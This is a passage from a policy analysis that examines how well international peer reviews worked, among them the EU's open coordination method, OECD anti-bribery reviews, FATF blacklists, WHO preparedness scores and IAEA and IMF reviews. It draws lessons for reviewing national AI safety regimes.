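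The experts were usually too junior to change policy, so their ministries decided what to do with each report and often did nothing. An invited speaker said that even people in the same building barely knew what the groups were doing. Jongen heard similar complaints from bribery delegates, who said their colleagues at home paid little attention. The participants came to share some vocabulary about goals. A few changed how they worked, and one country out of more than twenty changed its policy. Mattocks did not try to measure results for the public.

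Kröger (2009), introducing a collection of studies on the OMC, lists other reasons why learning fell short, including language barriers, too many documents, too little time for discussion and the absence of senior politicians. Some of these are easy to fix, and a network of AI testing bodies that meets in English with a short agenda may not have them. It would still need someone senior to take the results back to their government.

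The social OMC, which covered poverty, pensions and health care, used indicators, joint reports and peer reviews. *Inside the Social OMC's Learning Tools* (Lelie and Vanhercke, 2013) gives a favourable account of these tools, though it is partly an insider's view because Peter Lelie worked for Belgium's social security ministry. It draws on earlier research and on two assessments made in 2011 and 2012, one of the whole social OMC and the other the first systematic study of its peer reviews.

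The second assessment found limited evidence that any single peer review changed the host country's policy. Hosts often had their own reasons to volunteer, including to show off their programmes. But officials sometimes changed their minds about a programme when they had to explain it to foreign colleagues, so countries that meant to teach others could also learn from the review. Participants also felt more pressure than one would expect from a friendly meeting.

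Elsewhere in the social OMC, Lelie and Vanhercke found that child poverty and other neglected subjects had moved up national agendas. In some countries, officials began to use EU indicators and targets in their ordinary work, and ministries cooperated more closely. Goals and methods changed most, and policies changed in some places, but the amount of change varied widely between countries. Researchers disagree about whether the changes were welcome, because some think the OMC spread market-friendly welfare reforms.

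Borrás and Radaelli tried to count such effects across the whole method. For the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS), they collected 52 journal articles that other scholars had cited at least once and recorded the effects each one reported.

| Effect reported | Articles |
|---|---|
| Spread of information, or learning | 25 |
| Cheap talk (words without action) | 14 |
| Convergence | 8 |
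| Support for binding law | 6 |
| None of these | 15 |

The numbers add up to 68 because some of the 52 articles reported more than one effect. They measure what scholars wrote, not what governments did. Twenty-nine of the articles contained no original data, and only one relied on explicitly quantitative methods. Still, if policies had been converging strongly, more than eight articles would probably have reported it.

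Radaelli's 2008 review of the research, summarised in the SIEPS study, found some learning among officials who met at EU level and a limited shift in governments' economic ideas towards one another. It found almost no sign of countries learning from experiments by local and regional governments. This is a problem for Sabel and Zeitlin's case for letting countries try different policies, which depends on someone noticing what worked.

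### Why optimists and sceptics disagree

Zeitlin has remained one of the main optimists, and defines influence broadly. According to Mattocks, who adopted the definition, it covers changes in how officials think about a problem, in the political agenda and in particular programmes. It also includes better coordination inside governments, new roles for outside groups, and greater awareness of what other countries do. By this standard, the OMC has had a fair amount of influence.

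Zeitlin also stresses leverage, in which people use EU goals to push domestic reforms past opponents. In Belgium, for example, key figures in the pension debate used the OMC to press for particular changes. The EU's inability to punish anyone hardly matters to them as long as citing an EU goal strengthens their argument.

The political scientists Manuele Citi and Martin Rhodes questioned how anyone can know whether the OMC caused an observed policy change. Martin Lodge, another political scientist, examined the method's design in pensions and the information society and concluded that it lacked three things needed for effective control: clear standards, accurate information and participants who are willing to change. Kröger's own study of France and Germany found that the OMC had no effect on the main social policies, and that only a small minority of the people involved in them knew about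 the National Action Plans. Homelessness, debt and ethnic minorities did get more attention.

Lelie and Vanhercke think the two camps are often answering different questions. Some scholars examine whether the OMC's design could work, while others examine what it has done. A scholar who sees vague objectives and no sanctions will expect little from the method, and may never check whether a ministry found a use for it anyway. Lelie and Vanhercke also complain that critics often judge an old version of the method and overlook later improvements to its indicators and peer reviews.

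This explains the gap between Lodge and Zeitlin fairly well, but not the findings of Büchs and Kröger, who did look at national policy and found little change beyond new wording and more attention to the issues. Some of the disagreement is also about the method's purpose. As Kröger points out, a scholar who thinks governments meant to build a more social Europe will judge the same record differently from one who thinks they mainly wanted more competitive economies.

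The optimists' best evidence does little to show convergence. Lelie and Vanhercke consider "creative appropriation", in which governments and campaigners use EU ideas for their own ends, the strongest way the OMC affects social policy. But if Belgian reformers cite the EU to change pensions and German ones cite it to change unemployment benefits, the method has influenced both countries without making them more alike. It might even make them less alike, since people borrow whatever supports their existing plans.

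### Reforms that governments already wanted

Governments wrote their own reports for the OMC and had an incentive to list any reform that seemed to fit. A ministry that had spent three years preparing a change to unemployment benefits could present it as a response to the EU's guidelines, and the Commission could then cite it as a success. Kröger found something similar in France and Germany, where the major reforms in the national plans were under way before the OMC existed. The Tavistock Institute likewise found that countries that carried out the whole eEurope agenda did so for reasons unrelated to it.

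Researchers can't simply compare Europe with and without the OMC, because every member state took part. The OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the Nordic Council were also comparing countries and giving advice in the same years. Domestic politics could outweigh all of these influences. In Italy and Poland, labour market reforms stopped and started as pro-European and Eurosceptic governments replaced each other, according to a study by Anna Gwiazda that Borrás and Radaelli cite.

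Studies of employment, social, health and research policy have mostly found larger effects in countries whose arrangements differed most from the EU's guidelines. Pressure from the OMC could explain this pattern, but so could domestic problems, since a country with unusually high unemployment also has the strongest reasons of its own to change its employment policy. In the Baltic states, which were joining the EU, researchers linked learning to the conditions for membership, and soft methods cannot count on being paired with such a large reward.

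Borrás and Radaelli conclude that only careful studies of a few countries can separate the causes of a reform, by tracing who proposed it, when, and what changed opponents' minds. Even then, the OMC may be only one of several causes, and may have tipped a domestic debate. The same problem will arise with AI policy. If Australia legislates on incident reporting, the healthcare breach of June 2026 will be enough to explain it, so it will be hard to tell whether an international statement urging the same thing also contributed.

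### Recommendations with money attached

Since 2011 the EU has advised individual countries through the European Semester, a yearly cycle of economic coordination. The Commission studies each country and proposes country-specific recommendations, which the Council of national ministers adopts. The Commission then grades each government's progress. The grades make it easier to see whether governments follow the advice, although the Commission is judging progress on recommendations it drafted.

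By June 2026, member states had made at least "some progress" on 50% of the recommendations they received in July 2025, according to the European Commission. They had fully implemented 3%, made substantial progress on about 7%, and made only "some progress" on the other 40%. Progress was limited on 42%, a grade that can include measures a government has credibly announced but not yet adopted, and there was none on 8%. The Commission called this good progress. A pension or court reform can easily take more than a year, but 3% is still a low rate of full implementation.

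The recommendations differ by country, so following them doesn't necessarily make policies alike. In 2026, for example, the Commission advised Denmark to help small firms innovate and Hungary to strengthen its measures against corruption.

After the COVID-19 pandemic, the EU also tied money to reforms through the Recovery and Resilience Facility, which paid governments as they met agreed milestones and targets. The Commission says that the facility supported ambitious reforms of pensions, courts, labour markets and taxes, and it takes these into account when it grades progress on the recommendations. The share of recommendations with at least some progress was broadly the same in 2026 as in 2025, but the facility was running in both years, so the comparison can't show whether the money had raised the share earlier.

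There are other reasons to think money helps. Governments did more about eEurope where EU regional funds backed it, and Lelie and Vanhercke found that the European Social Fund, which pays for employment and social projects, gave the social OMC financial support. In the strictness game, a government has more to lose from exposure if it can also lose a payment. But governments resist such conditions. When the Commission tried to make research funding conditional on following its charter for researchers, a strong backlash led it to settle for milder wording.

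The European Commission (2025) has nevertheless proposed something similar for the EU's next long-term budget. National spending plans would have to address all or a significant part of the problems identified in the Semester, especially those in the country-specific recommendations. Some peer review continues, as the EU's employment and social protection committees, EMCO and SPC (2026), also examine each country's progress. But a government that fears losing a payment is no longer responding to soft coordination alone. Governments that share a smaller budget, or none, can't copy this arrangement.

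### The Coordinated Plan on AI

The EU has tried something close to the OMC on artificial intelligence. In 2018 the Commission adopted a Coordinated Plan on AI with the member states, which were to write national AI strategies, invest more and exchange good practice. In a 2021 update, the Commission asked them to carry out those strategies on time and to align their policies with the EU's. The plan dealt mainly with investment and industry and only partly with risk.

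In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors published a special report on the plan. According to Pingen (2024), it covered how the Commission coordinated the plan, supported AI companies and funded research. The auditors found that the Commission had acted on the important subjects but had not coordinated EU and national measures effectively, because it lacked the necessary powers and information. Four countries still had no AI strategy. The European Court of Auditors (2024) also found that the Commission had not monitored investment systematically, and that the EU had not increased AI investment as fast as global leaders.

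The European Commission (2024) replied that the plan had evidently succeeded, since 23 of the 27 member states had adopted strategies, some of them late. The Commission was counting documents, a measure much like the OECD's asterisks that Pollitt complained about, whereas the auditors wanted to know whether the documents had led governments to act together. The Commission's research centre had tracked the plan from the start, paying particular attention to which governments had adopted strategies. The Commission did not start building a system with the OECD to track how governments carried out their strategies and how much they invested until 2023, five years into the plan.

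National governments largely sided with the auditors. Agence Europe obtained a draft of their response, which asked for a revision of the plan and said that the 2018 investment targets "can no longer serve as a benchmark" (*EU Council wants more investment in AI*). Ministers approved the final text in November 2024 (Council of the EU, *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024*, 2024). By then the targets were six years old, and ChatGPT had appeared since they were set. A shared standard for testing frontier models would probably need revision much more often than every six years.

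The plan did better at getting governments to state common goals than at changing what they did. But the audit is an imperfect guide to AI safety, because it examined the Commission's work and not each government's, and because countries competing for AI investment have less reason to share plans than testing bodies have to share methods. It also covered the EU's regulatory reforms only up to 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, so it can't show whether binding rules have brought member states' policies closer together.

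## What have the stricter reviews of bribery and money laundering achieved?

Governments that ignored the EU's guidelines under the OMC faced almost no consequences. Two other review systems impose stronger ones, and supporters of peer pressure often cite them as proof that it works. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery checks whether governments punish their own companies for bribing officials abroad. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) checks whether governments keep criminals and terrorists from moving money through banks, and publishes lists of countries that do this badly.

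### How the bribery reviews got stricter

Thirty-four governments signed the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997, and 46 countries now belong to it. Each must make bribing another country's officials a crime under its own law. The standard in the official commentary, which Pieth (2014) reprints, is "functional equivalence" between national measures rather than uniformity, so a country can keep its own legal system if its penalties have the same effect.

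The working group reviews members in phases. Phase 1, which the original members finished by 1999, compared the wording of each new law with the convention. Phase 2 began in 2002 and checked whether officials applied the law correctly, though *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) describes its reports as still mostly about legal implementation. In Phase 3, from 2010, reviewers asked which cases a government had investigated and what had happened to each. They told Australia that only one of 28 cases referred to its federal police had led to prosecutions. Phase 4 follows up on unfinished recommendations and each country's particular weaknesses.

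Phase 3 reports describe individual companies' cases in detail, but the group still depends on governments caring about their image. "We cannot literally force them to do anything," its chair, Drago Kos, said in 2015.

### Asking companies about bribes

To find out whether the reviews reduced bribery, researchers need companies to admit to it, and companies have good reason to lie, especially once prosecutors at home take an interest. Jensen and Malesky studied a yearly survey of foreign firms in Vietnam that asked directly about unofficial payments. The share of firms from convention countries that refused to answer rose from about 26% before Phase 3 to 33% after it. Researchers who counted only the answers could have mistaken the extra refusals for a fall in bribery.

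The study used a list experiment, which lets a firm admit to a bribe without anyone knowing that it has. Half of the firms, chosen at random, saw a list of three ordinary things a company might do to get its business licence, such as hiring a local law firm, and reported how many they had done but not which ones. The other half saw the same list plus a fourth item, paying an informal charge to speed things up. Nobody can tell from an answer of "two" whether one of the two was the bribe.

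Firms were randomly assigned a short or a long list, so the two groups should have done the ordinary activities equally often, and any difference between their averages comes from the extra item on the long list. Firms with the short list reported 1.629 activities on average, and firms with the long list reported 1.882. The difference is 0.253, so about 25% of firms had paid a bribe.

Jensen and Malesky then compared firms from convention countries with firms from outside the convention, mainly from Taiwan and Singapore. For each group, they looked at how bribery differed between firms that entered Vietnam before 2010 and firms that entered afterwards. They compared these changes because convention countries are richer and more democratic on average, so a difference in bribery levels alone would prove little. This difference-in-differences design assumes that without Phase 3, both groups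 would have changed by the same amount.

Bribery by members' firms fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to outsiders, after adjusting for industry, firm size and similar factors. Most of that difference came from a 14.4-point rise in bribery by outsiders over the same period. Members' firms bribed only about 5 points less than before.

The results also depended on whether a firm's home government had investigated or punished any company for bribery abroad. The last column below is Jensen and Malesky's estimate, and the middle column is calculated from it by subtraction.

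| Firm's home country | Change in bribery after Phase 3 began | Change relative to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the convention | Up 14.4 points | |
| Member, no enforcement | Up 0.5 points | 13.9 points lower |
| Member, some enforcement | Down 8.1 points | 22.5 points lower |

On these figures, only firms whose governments enforced the law bribed less than before. Firms from the other member countries held steady while firms from outside the convention bribed more. Jensen and Malesky attribute this difference to reputation, since the member-country firms had little to fear at home. The 13.9-point estimate has a standard error of almost 10, so it could be due to chance. But a separate comparison supports it. Japan and South Korea were barely enforcing the convention, yet their firms did 21 points better than firms from Taiwan and Singapore. Reputation may not be the whole explanation,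 because American prosecutors could also prosecute some of these companies.

The list experiment also can't detect bribes that a firm pays through a consultant, since hiring a law firm was one of the ordinary items. The survey found no robust fall in kickbacks on government contracts, and the wording of that question didn't allow a comparison over time.

### Did the bribery move to other firms?

Jensen and Malesky had not expected outsiders to bribe more. In their account for general readers, they suggest that bribery may have been rising throughout Vietnam, or that officials demanded more from outsiders to make up for lost income. The convention may also have driven members' firms out of some industries, leaving less competition there. If either of the last two explanations is right, the reviews pushed up the outsiders' figures, and the 19.3 points overstate what the reviews achieved.

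Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) formalised the competitive explanation as a model of "regulatory leakage". When firms under review stop bribing, their rivals have a better chance of winning the contract or licence, so bribery becomes a better investment for those rivals. According to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, firms from countries outside the convention increased their bribery in Vietnam enough to offset the reduction by members' firms. Members' firms may also have hidden some of their bribes. The same research found that firms from countries that enforce the convention were more likely to subcontract to local businesses to conceal bribes.

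Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, tested the idea worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019, but used only the 658 that first came to light outside the company's home country, because a government that started prosecuting its own firms would otherwise have looked more corrupt.

Six years after a country entered Phase 3, its firms had about one fewer case a year relative to firms from countries that had not. Members had averaged only 0.74 cases a year before Phase 3, and a country can't have fewer than zero, so part of that gap must come from an increase in cases among the other countries' firms. Entering Phase 2 had no visible effect.

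To separate the fall in members' bribery from the rise in outsiders' bribery, Crippa and colleagues compared markets by how much members' firms competed there with outsiders. Where there was little competition, members' bribery fell by about as much as the usual level of bribery in the comparison group, and outsiders had no reason to change. Where competition was strongest, they estimate that outsiders added nearly two cases for every one that members gave up. That estimate assumes that members cut back equally in every market. If they cut back more where they had more rivals, outsiders added fewer cases for each one that members gave up.

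The global study counted detected cases and the Vietnamese one counted admitted bribes, and both found an effect in the same direction. Malesky worked on both, so they aren't fully independent, but they share little data or method. Firms under review did change, so I would not call this a failure of review. But a government that signed up to reduce bribery worldwide, rather than bribery by its own companies, got much less than the headline figure suggests.

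### Prosecutors from another country

Firms bribed less where their home governments enforced their laws against foreign bribery. *The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) found that a country was twenty times more likely to enforce its own law if its companies had faced an American case. The United States has banned foreign bribery since 1977 under its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which also covers many foreign companies, including those with shares on American exchanges.

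Washington Monthly's *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* (2012) quotes the exact finding, which concerns the odds of a country's first case. Multiplying the odds by twenty multiplies the probability by less than twenty. If a country had a 2% chance of bringing its first case in a given year, the odds would be 2 to 98. Twenty times that is 40 to 98, or a chance of about 29%, which is still a very large effect. Germany and Britain both completed their first cases only after American authorities had pursued Daimler and British Aerospace.

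Kaczmarek and Newman thought an American case against a foreign firm could warn other firms in its home country, help prosecutors there win resources, and give opposition parties an issue. There were plenty of such cases. Mondaq (2010) reported that the OECD's 2010 review of the United States found prosecutions had grown from fewer than five a year in 2001–2005 to nearly 19 a year in 2006–2009. Of the ten companies that had paid the largest settlements by 2012, nine were foreign.

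The twentyfold increase shrank to about 4.5-fold when Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover?*, repeated the analysis with ten more years of data and official OECD records. They found no clear effect of American prosecutions on whether countries kept enforcing after their first case. When they also accounted for how much each country exported to corrupt places, the American effect was no longer distinguishable from zero even for first cases. German and British companies sell a lot everywhere, so they have more chances to pay bribes, and both American and home prosecutors have more to find.

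Acorn and Allen also found no clear effect of the peer reviews on enforcement. Eight of the original signatories had still not completed a case more than twenty years after the convention took effect. This seems to clash with Crippa and colleagues, who counted 259 cases enforced by members in the five years before 2010 and 641 in the five years starting in 2010. But Acorn and Allen recorded only whether a country had brought a new case in a given year, so their data would not show a country going from one case a year to ten. With only 29 countries, they could also have missed a modest effect.

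A handful of countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, did most of the enforcement. The reviews probably encouraged governments that were already prosecuting to do more, but there is little evidence that the reviews got inactive governments to start. Every member passed a law, but enforcement remained uneven.

All of these results rest on a binding convention. Brewster (2017) argues that the convention was decisive for American enforcement too. Before it, prosecuting only American companies put them at a disadvantage, and prosecuting foreign ones looked like imposing American law on others. The convention made the ban a shared legal principle, so prosecutors could pursue both American firms and their foreign rivals. It didn't oblige the United States to keep enforcing its own act, and in February 2025 the Trump administration ordered a pause in enforcement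 because of concerns about the competitiveness of American firms.

### FATF's marks and lists

FATF has no comparable treaty. Governments founded it in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug profits, and its standard is a set of 40 recommendations, which it later extended to terrorist financing. Under these, governments should require banks to take steps such as finding out who ultimately owns an account and reporting suspicious transactions. Most countries have committed themselves to the recommendations through FATF or one of its nine regional bodies.

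About once a decade, a team of experts carries out a "mutual evaluation" of each country, using a handbook of nearly 200 pages. The team checks the country's laws first and then visits to see how well they work. FATF rates the laws and their effectiveness separately, and countries generally score better on their laws. A parliament can quickly pass a law copied from elsewhere, but thousands of bank employees then have to apply it.

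Company formation shows how wide this gap can be. A person can hide money through a shell company, which exists on paper and conceals its owner. Crippa and colleagues cite field experiments on anonymous companies in which private actors often disregarded international rules and showed little concern about the penalties.

A poor evaluation can put a country on one of FATF's public lists. The grey list names countries that have serious gaps but have promised at a high political level to fix them, and FATF monitors them more closely. The blacklist names the worst cases. For Iran and North Korea, FATF has asked governments to make their banks restrict or end business with the whole country. FATF's members at first rejected blacklists and relied on peer pressure. They adopted lists in 2000 and revised them several times before settling on the present system around 2010.

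Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that the lists work because banks and investors pull back from listed countries, which pushes those governments to pass the laws FATF wants sooner so they can get off the list. This requires no order from FATF and no vote on sanctions. For it to work, Morse argues, the organisation must be a credible judge and the countries it monitors must compete for capital.

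### Do listed countries lose money?

The best evidence that markets punish countries that FATF lists was a statistical link between listing and a fall in a country's cross-border bank liabilities, roughly the foreign money held in its banks. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubted that markets explain FATF's influence. Later tests with a fuller record of listings and newer statistical methods supported that doubt, finding no significant link between listing and bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

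The way banks choose their clients may explain this. FATF's lists are only two of the dozens or even hundreds that banks are supposed to check, and some of them conflict. Banks also pay specialist companies for up-to-date risk profiles of individual clients, so a bank that already knows a particular Turkish exporter is sound learns little from a warning about Turkey.

Finding no significant link doesn't prove that listing is harmless, especially for a small country that loses its one important foreign bank, but it does suggest that the average cost is smaller than finance ministers think. They change their laws anyway because they expect a listing to hurt, and in the strictness game the expected cost of exposure is the one that matters. A review could therefore work for years even if listing costs almost nothing, until ministers notice that listed neighbours are doing fine.

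Ministers who act out of fear of a list also have a reason to do only what will get their country off it, and the easiest way to satisfy an evaluator is to pass a new law. This fits the pattern in which nearly all countries commit to the standards but apply them unevenly.

Public grades have had a similar effect on laws against human trafficking. The US State Department grades governments every year on their efforts to stop trafficking and puts some on a watch list. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), found that countries on the list were more likely to make trafficking a crime, as Jensen and Malesky recount. They concluded that grades work when a respected organisation issues them and many people hear about them. The grader is a single powerful government that can withhold some aid from the worst performers, so this is hardly pressure among equals. Nobody had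 shown that the watch list reduced trafficking itself.

### What a review of AI regimes could copy

The content of the bribery reviews seems to have mattered more than their number. Phase 2, the second round, had no visible effect on firms, but Phase 3, which examined actual cases, did. A review of AI regimes that only checked whether a country has a safety institute and a law would resemble Phase 1. In a review like Phase 3, reviewers would pick out the bad results from an institute's model tests and ask what the government did about each one. In Britain, the answer might be that it could do nothing, as the Commons committee pointed out.

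A peer review of AI safety regimes would run into secrecy sooner than the bribery group does. Criminal cases usually become public eventually, but companies often give test results to AI safety institutes in confidence. Reviewers would need permission to see those results, and the published report would have to leave some material out.

The timetable would also need to change for AI. Governments knew in advance when their Phase 3 review was due, which gave them and their companies a reason to act before the reviewers arrived. But reviewing the members took from 2010 to 2015, and an FATF round takes about ten years. Even five years covers several generations of frontier models, so a country could pass a review on the basis of tests that are no longer very informative. Short annual reviews of a few questions would suit AI better.

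Ratings are easy to copy but also easy to get wrong. The bribery group worked without ranking countries, while FATF and the State Department use grades or lists that a banker or journalist can understand quickly. Acorn and Allen show how a simple count can mislead. Hungary had completed more than two dozen enforcement actions, but they all came from one investigation. Finland had completed only a handful, but it brought new ones almost every year. Counting the models each institute has tested could mislead in the same way.

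Leakage could be worse in AI than in bribery. Crippa and colleagues found it where firms under review competed directly with firms outside, and AI developers compete for users almost everywhere. If a review led developers in member countries to delay risky models, developers elsewhere could take their customers, and Chinese companies that publish their models' weights would be well placed to do so. A system of review without China could still make American and European models safer, but lower risk from those models would not necessarily mean lower total risk.

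Penalties imposed by someone outside the review are the hardest part to copy. In AI, the EU comes closest to the role of the American prosecutors, since it can fine any company that sells general-purpose models in Europe, including American ones. But the governments whose companies American prosecutors pursued had already agreed by treaty that foreign bribery was a crime. The United States has made no such commitment about testing frontier models, and could treat a European fine as an attack on its industry.

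FATF's threat depended on the financial power of the United States, Britain and the EU, and the countries on its lists have mostly been developing ones. An AI blacklist would have to put pressure on the richest countries, which have the most dangerous models and are the hardest to frighten. A poor review of its AI oversight is unlikely to make lenders avoid the United States. Smaller countries have more to lose, since they want early access to new models and to other institutes' results. But the United States has the most influence over that access, and its regime most needs reviewing.

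## Does a good review mean that a country is safe?

FATF's evaluators usually find that a country's laws are better than the way officials apply them. But a country can do well on both and still be in danger if the reviewers looked at the wrong things, and often nobody finds out until something goes wrong. A pandemic, a banking collapse, a nuclear accident and decades of air crashes have tested countries that outsiders had already reviewed.

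### Health scores and COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Joint External Evaluations in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. A government volunteers, scores its own readiness for outbreaks, and then reviews the scores with a visiting team of experts. Each of the 49 indicators is scored from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that 113 countries had completed an evaluation by the end of 2021. The Global Health Security Index has scored 195 countries since 2019 using public information, so governments don't have to volunteer. It also covers conditions outside the health system, such as how effective the government is.

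The United States ranked first on the Index and scored 82% in its WHO evaluation, compared with 46% for Bangladesh. It then had four times as many COVID-19 deaths per million people as Bangladesh.

That comparison is a poor test of the scores, partly because Americans are older on average and partly because some countries counted deaths better than others. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%. Good laboratories and surveillance raise a country's score, but they also help it record more of its deaths, which could make its results look worse.

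Researchers can reduce the counting problem by using excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, did this for 183 countries. They adjusted for age by dividing each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age.

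Suppose a country has 9 million people under 65 and 1 million older people, and the American rates are 0.5 deaths per 1,000 for the younger group and 10 per 1,000 for the older one. At American rates, the expected number of deaths is 4,500 + 10,000 = 14,500. If the country had 29,000 excess deaths, its ratio is 2, meaning it had twice the expected number.

Before this adjustment, countries with higher Index scores had slightly more excess deaths, though the link was weak enough to be chance (a correlation of 0.11). Afterwards they had fewer (−0.39), and the score accounted for about 15% of the variation in excess deaths (the square of the correlation).

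Even this result depends on who estimated the deaths. It held with figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, but not with those from the WHO or *The Economist*. Many countries don't register every death, and the Institute fills the gaps with a model that uses other facts about each country, so the model may have produced some of the link. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity that helped create the Index.

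The link between scores and deaths also changed over time. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates across the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no link, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths (−0.55). Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, studied 91 countries and found that those with higher WHO scores had more deaths at three months, but found no significant link at six or twelve months.

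National income is the hardest factor to separate from preparedness, because rich countries score higher and also have better hospitals and healthier public finances. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Across all 59, higher preparedness scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. In separate analyses of advanced and emerging economies, the link was no longer significant in most years. Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, but much of the original link was evidently a difference between richer and poorer countries.

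Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, did find that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths after adjusting for income and corruption, but only in countries that aren't islands. They estimated that a mainland country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people would have had about 27 fewer if its score had been ten points higher. Islands had far fewer deaths whatever their scores, probably because they could close their borders.

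Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, found no meaningful link across 177 countries between any preparedness measure and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Age alone accounted for about 47% of the variation in that share. Countries where people trusted one another and their government more, and where corruption was lower, had fewer infections. Similarly, Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that the Index category most closely linked to deaths was the one covering politics, society and infrastructure. I think the scores had some predictive value, but much of it came from well-governed countries coping better with most emergencies.

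The WHO scores matched outcomes better for familiar diseases. Jain and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019, even after adjusting for income and access to health care. Lee and colleagues found the same for influenza and pneumonia.

Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The evaluation mostly checks whether policies and systems exist, not how good they are or whether a country can expand them quickly. In April 2020 the United States had done nearly 4 million tests, while Nigeria, with almost two-thirds as many people, had done about 7,000. Political leaders also made many of the main decisions themselves, and outsiders can learn little about how a president will behave from a review of public health agencies.

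### Ireland's banks

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) normally examines each member's economy every year, and it sometimes reviews the financial system in more depth. It did both in Ireland in 2006. By then Irish house prices had more than quadrupled in ten years, and banks were borrowing heavily abroad to pay for the boom.

The IMF's *Ireland*, the staff report on that year's consultation, found that the financial system continued to perform well, although rapid credit growth made it vulnerable. Irish central bankers told the Fund that recent stress tests indicated the major lenders had adequate buffers against a range of shocks. On the advice of the in-depth review, the Irish regulator raised the risk weighting on mortgages that were large compared with the value of the home, so banks had to hold more capital against them.

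In September 2008 the government had to guarantee nearly all the liabilities of the domestic banks. Two years later it asked for an emergency loan, and the IMF provided about $30 billion of a package of roughly $75 billion.

The Fund's Independent Evaluation Office later published Donovan (2016), *The IMF's Role in Ireland*, an account of what the staff had missed, though the views are the author's own. But the staff had worried about house prices for years. In 2000 they wrote that no industrial country in the previous 20 years had seen such a rise without a fall afterwards. In 2004 they found that the ratio of prices to rents was more than twice its historical average.

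The Fund's staff didn't see how much else depended on property prices. Taxes on property had kept the budget in balance or surplus, so a crash would hit public finances and the banks at the same time. Donovan partly blames analysis that was not comprehensive or rigorous enough. The Fund had also moved staff and attention away from smaller euro countries, and it skipped its 2008 consultation with Ireland. When the Irish authorities were reluctant to consider worse scenarios, the staff did not press them.

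A property boom also prevents the small failures that might have served as a warning. Borrowers who can't keep up their payments can sell their houses at a profit, so few loans go bad, and banks look soundest just before prices fall.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, sends teams of foreign experts to review national nuclear regulators. One team was in Tokyo from 25 to 30 June 2007, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007). The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* recounts that the team commended Japan for updating its laws and institutions after earlier incidents.

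It also identified weaknesses. Japan's regulator belonged to the economy ministry, whose job included promoting nuclear power. According to The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011), the IAEA advised Japan in 2007 to make sure the regulator was independent. The regulator was still in the ministry in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan (AESJ) later complained that the 2007 review had been limited in scope and that the government had never applied for the follow-up review. The society contrasted this with Sweden, where the head of the regulator had sought an outside review of the agency's competence and acted on the advice.

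After the accident the IAEA repeated its advice on independence, and in September 2012 Japan set up a new regulator. The IAEA reviewed it in 2016 and found it independent and transparent, but Japan's rules for inspecting plants were still too rigid. According to Claims Journal (2016), the team's leader said inspectors should be free to go where they want at any plant, at any time. A Japanese regulator who had helped the team said that the 2007 mission had also raised the inspection problem and that Japan had never acted on it.

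We can't know whether following the advice would have prevented the Fukushima disaster. The 2007 team reviewed the regulator and did not assess the height of sea walls. IAEA experts did visit a plant soon afterwards, but it was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and they went to investigate the effects of an earthquake in July 2007. World Nuclear News' *Follow-up IAEA mission publishes findings* (2008) reports that their second visit covered earthquake safety, fire safety and the condition of the plant, and that they confirmed there was no significant damage to the parts important for safety. Still, an independent regulator whose inspectors could go anywhere would have been more likely to ask Fukushima's owner about tsunamis and to insist on an answer.

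### Airlines and nuclear operators

Supporters of peer review often point to aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), another UN body, has audited how governments oversee air safety since 1999. Its auditors work through a standard list of questions on subjects such as pilot licensing and airline inspections. The edition they used between 2022 and 2024 had 790 questions. A country's score is the percentage of relevant questions on which the auditors find it satisfactory.

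ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* puts the average score for 159 countries at 68.7% in 2024, up from 62.5% in 2014. On repeat audits, scores rose in 50 cases, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15. Countries score highest on basic aviation law (78%) and lowest on fixing identified safety problems (57%).

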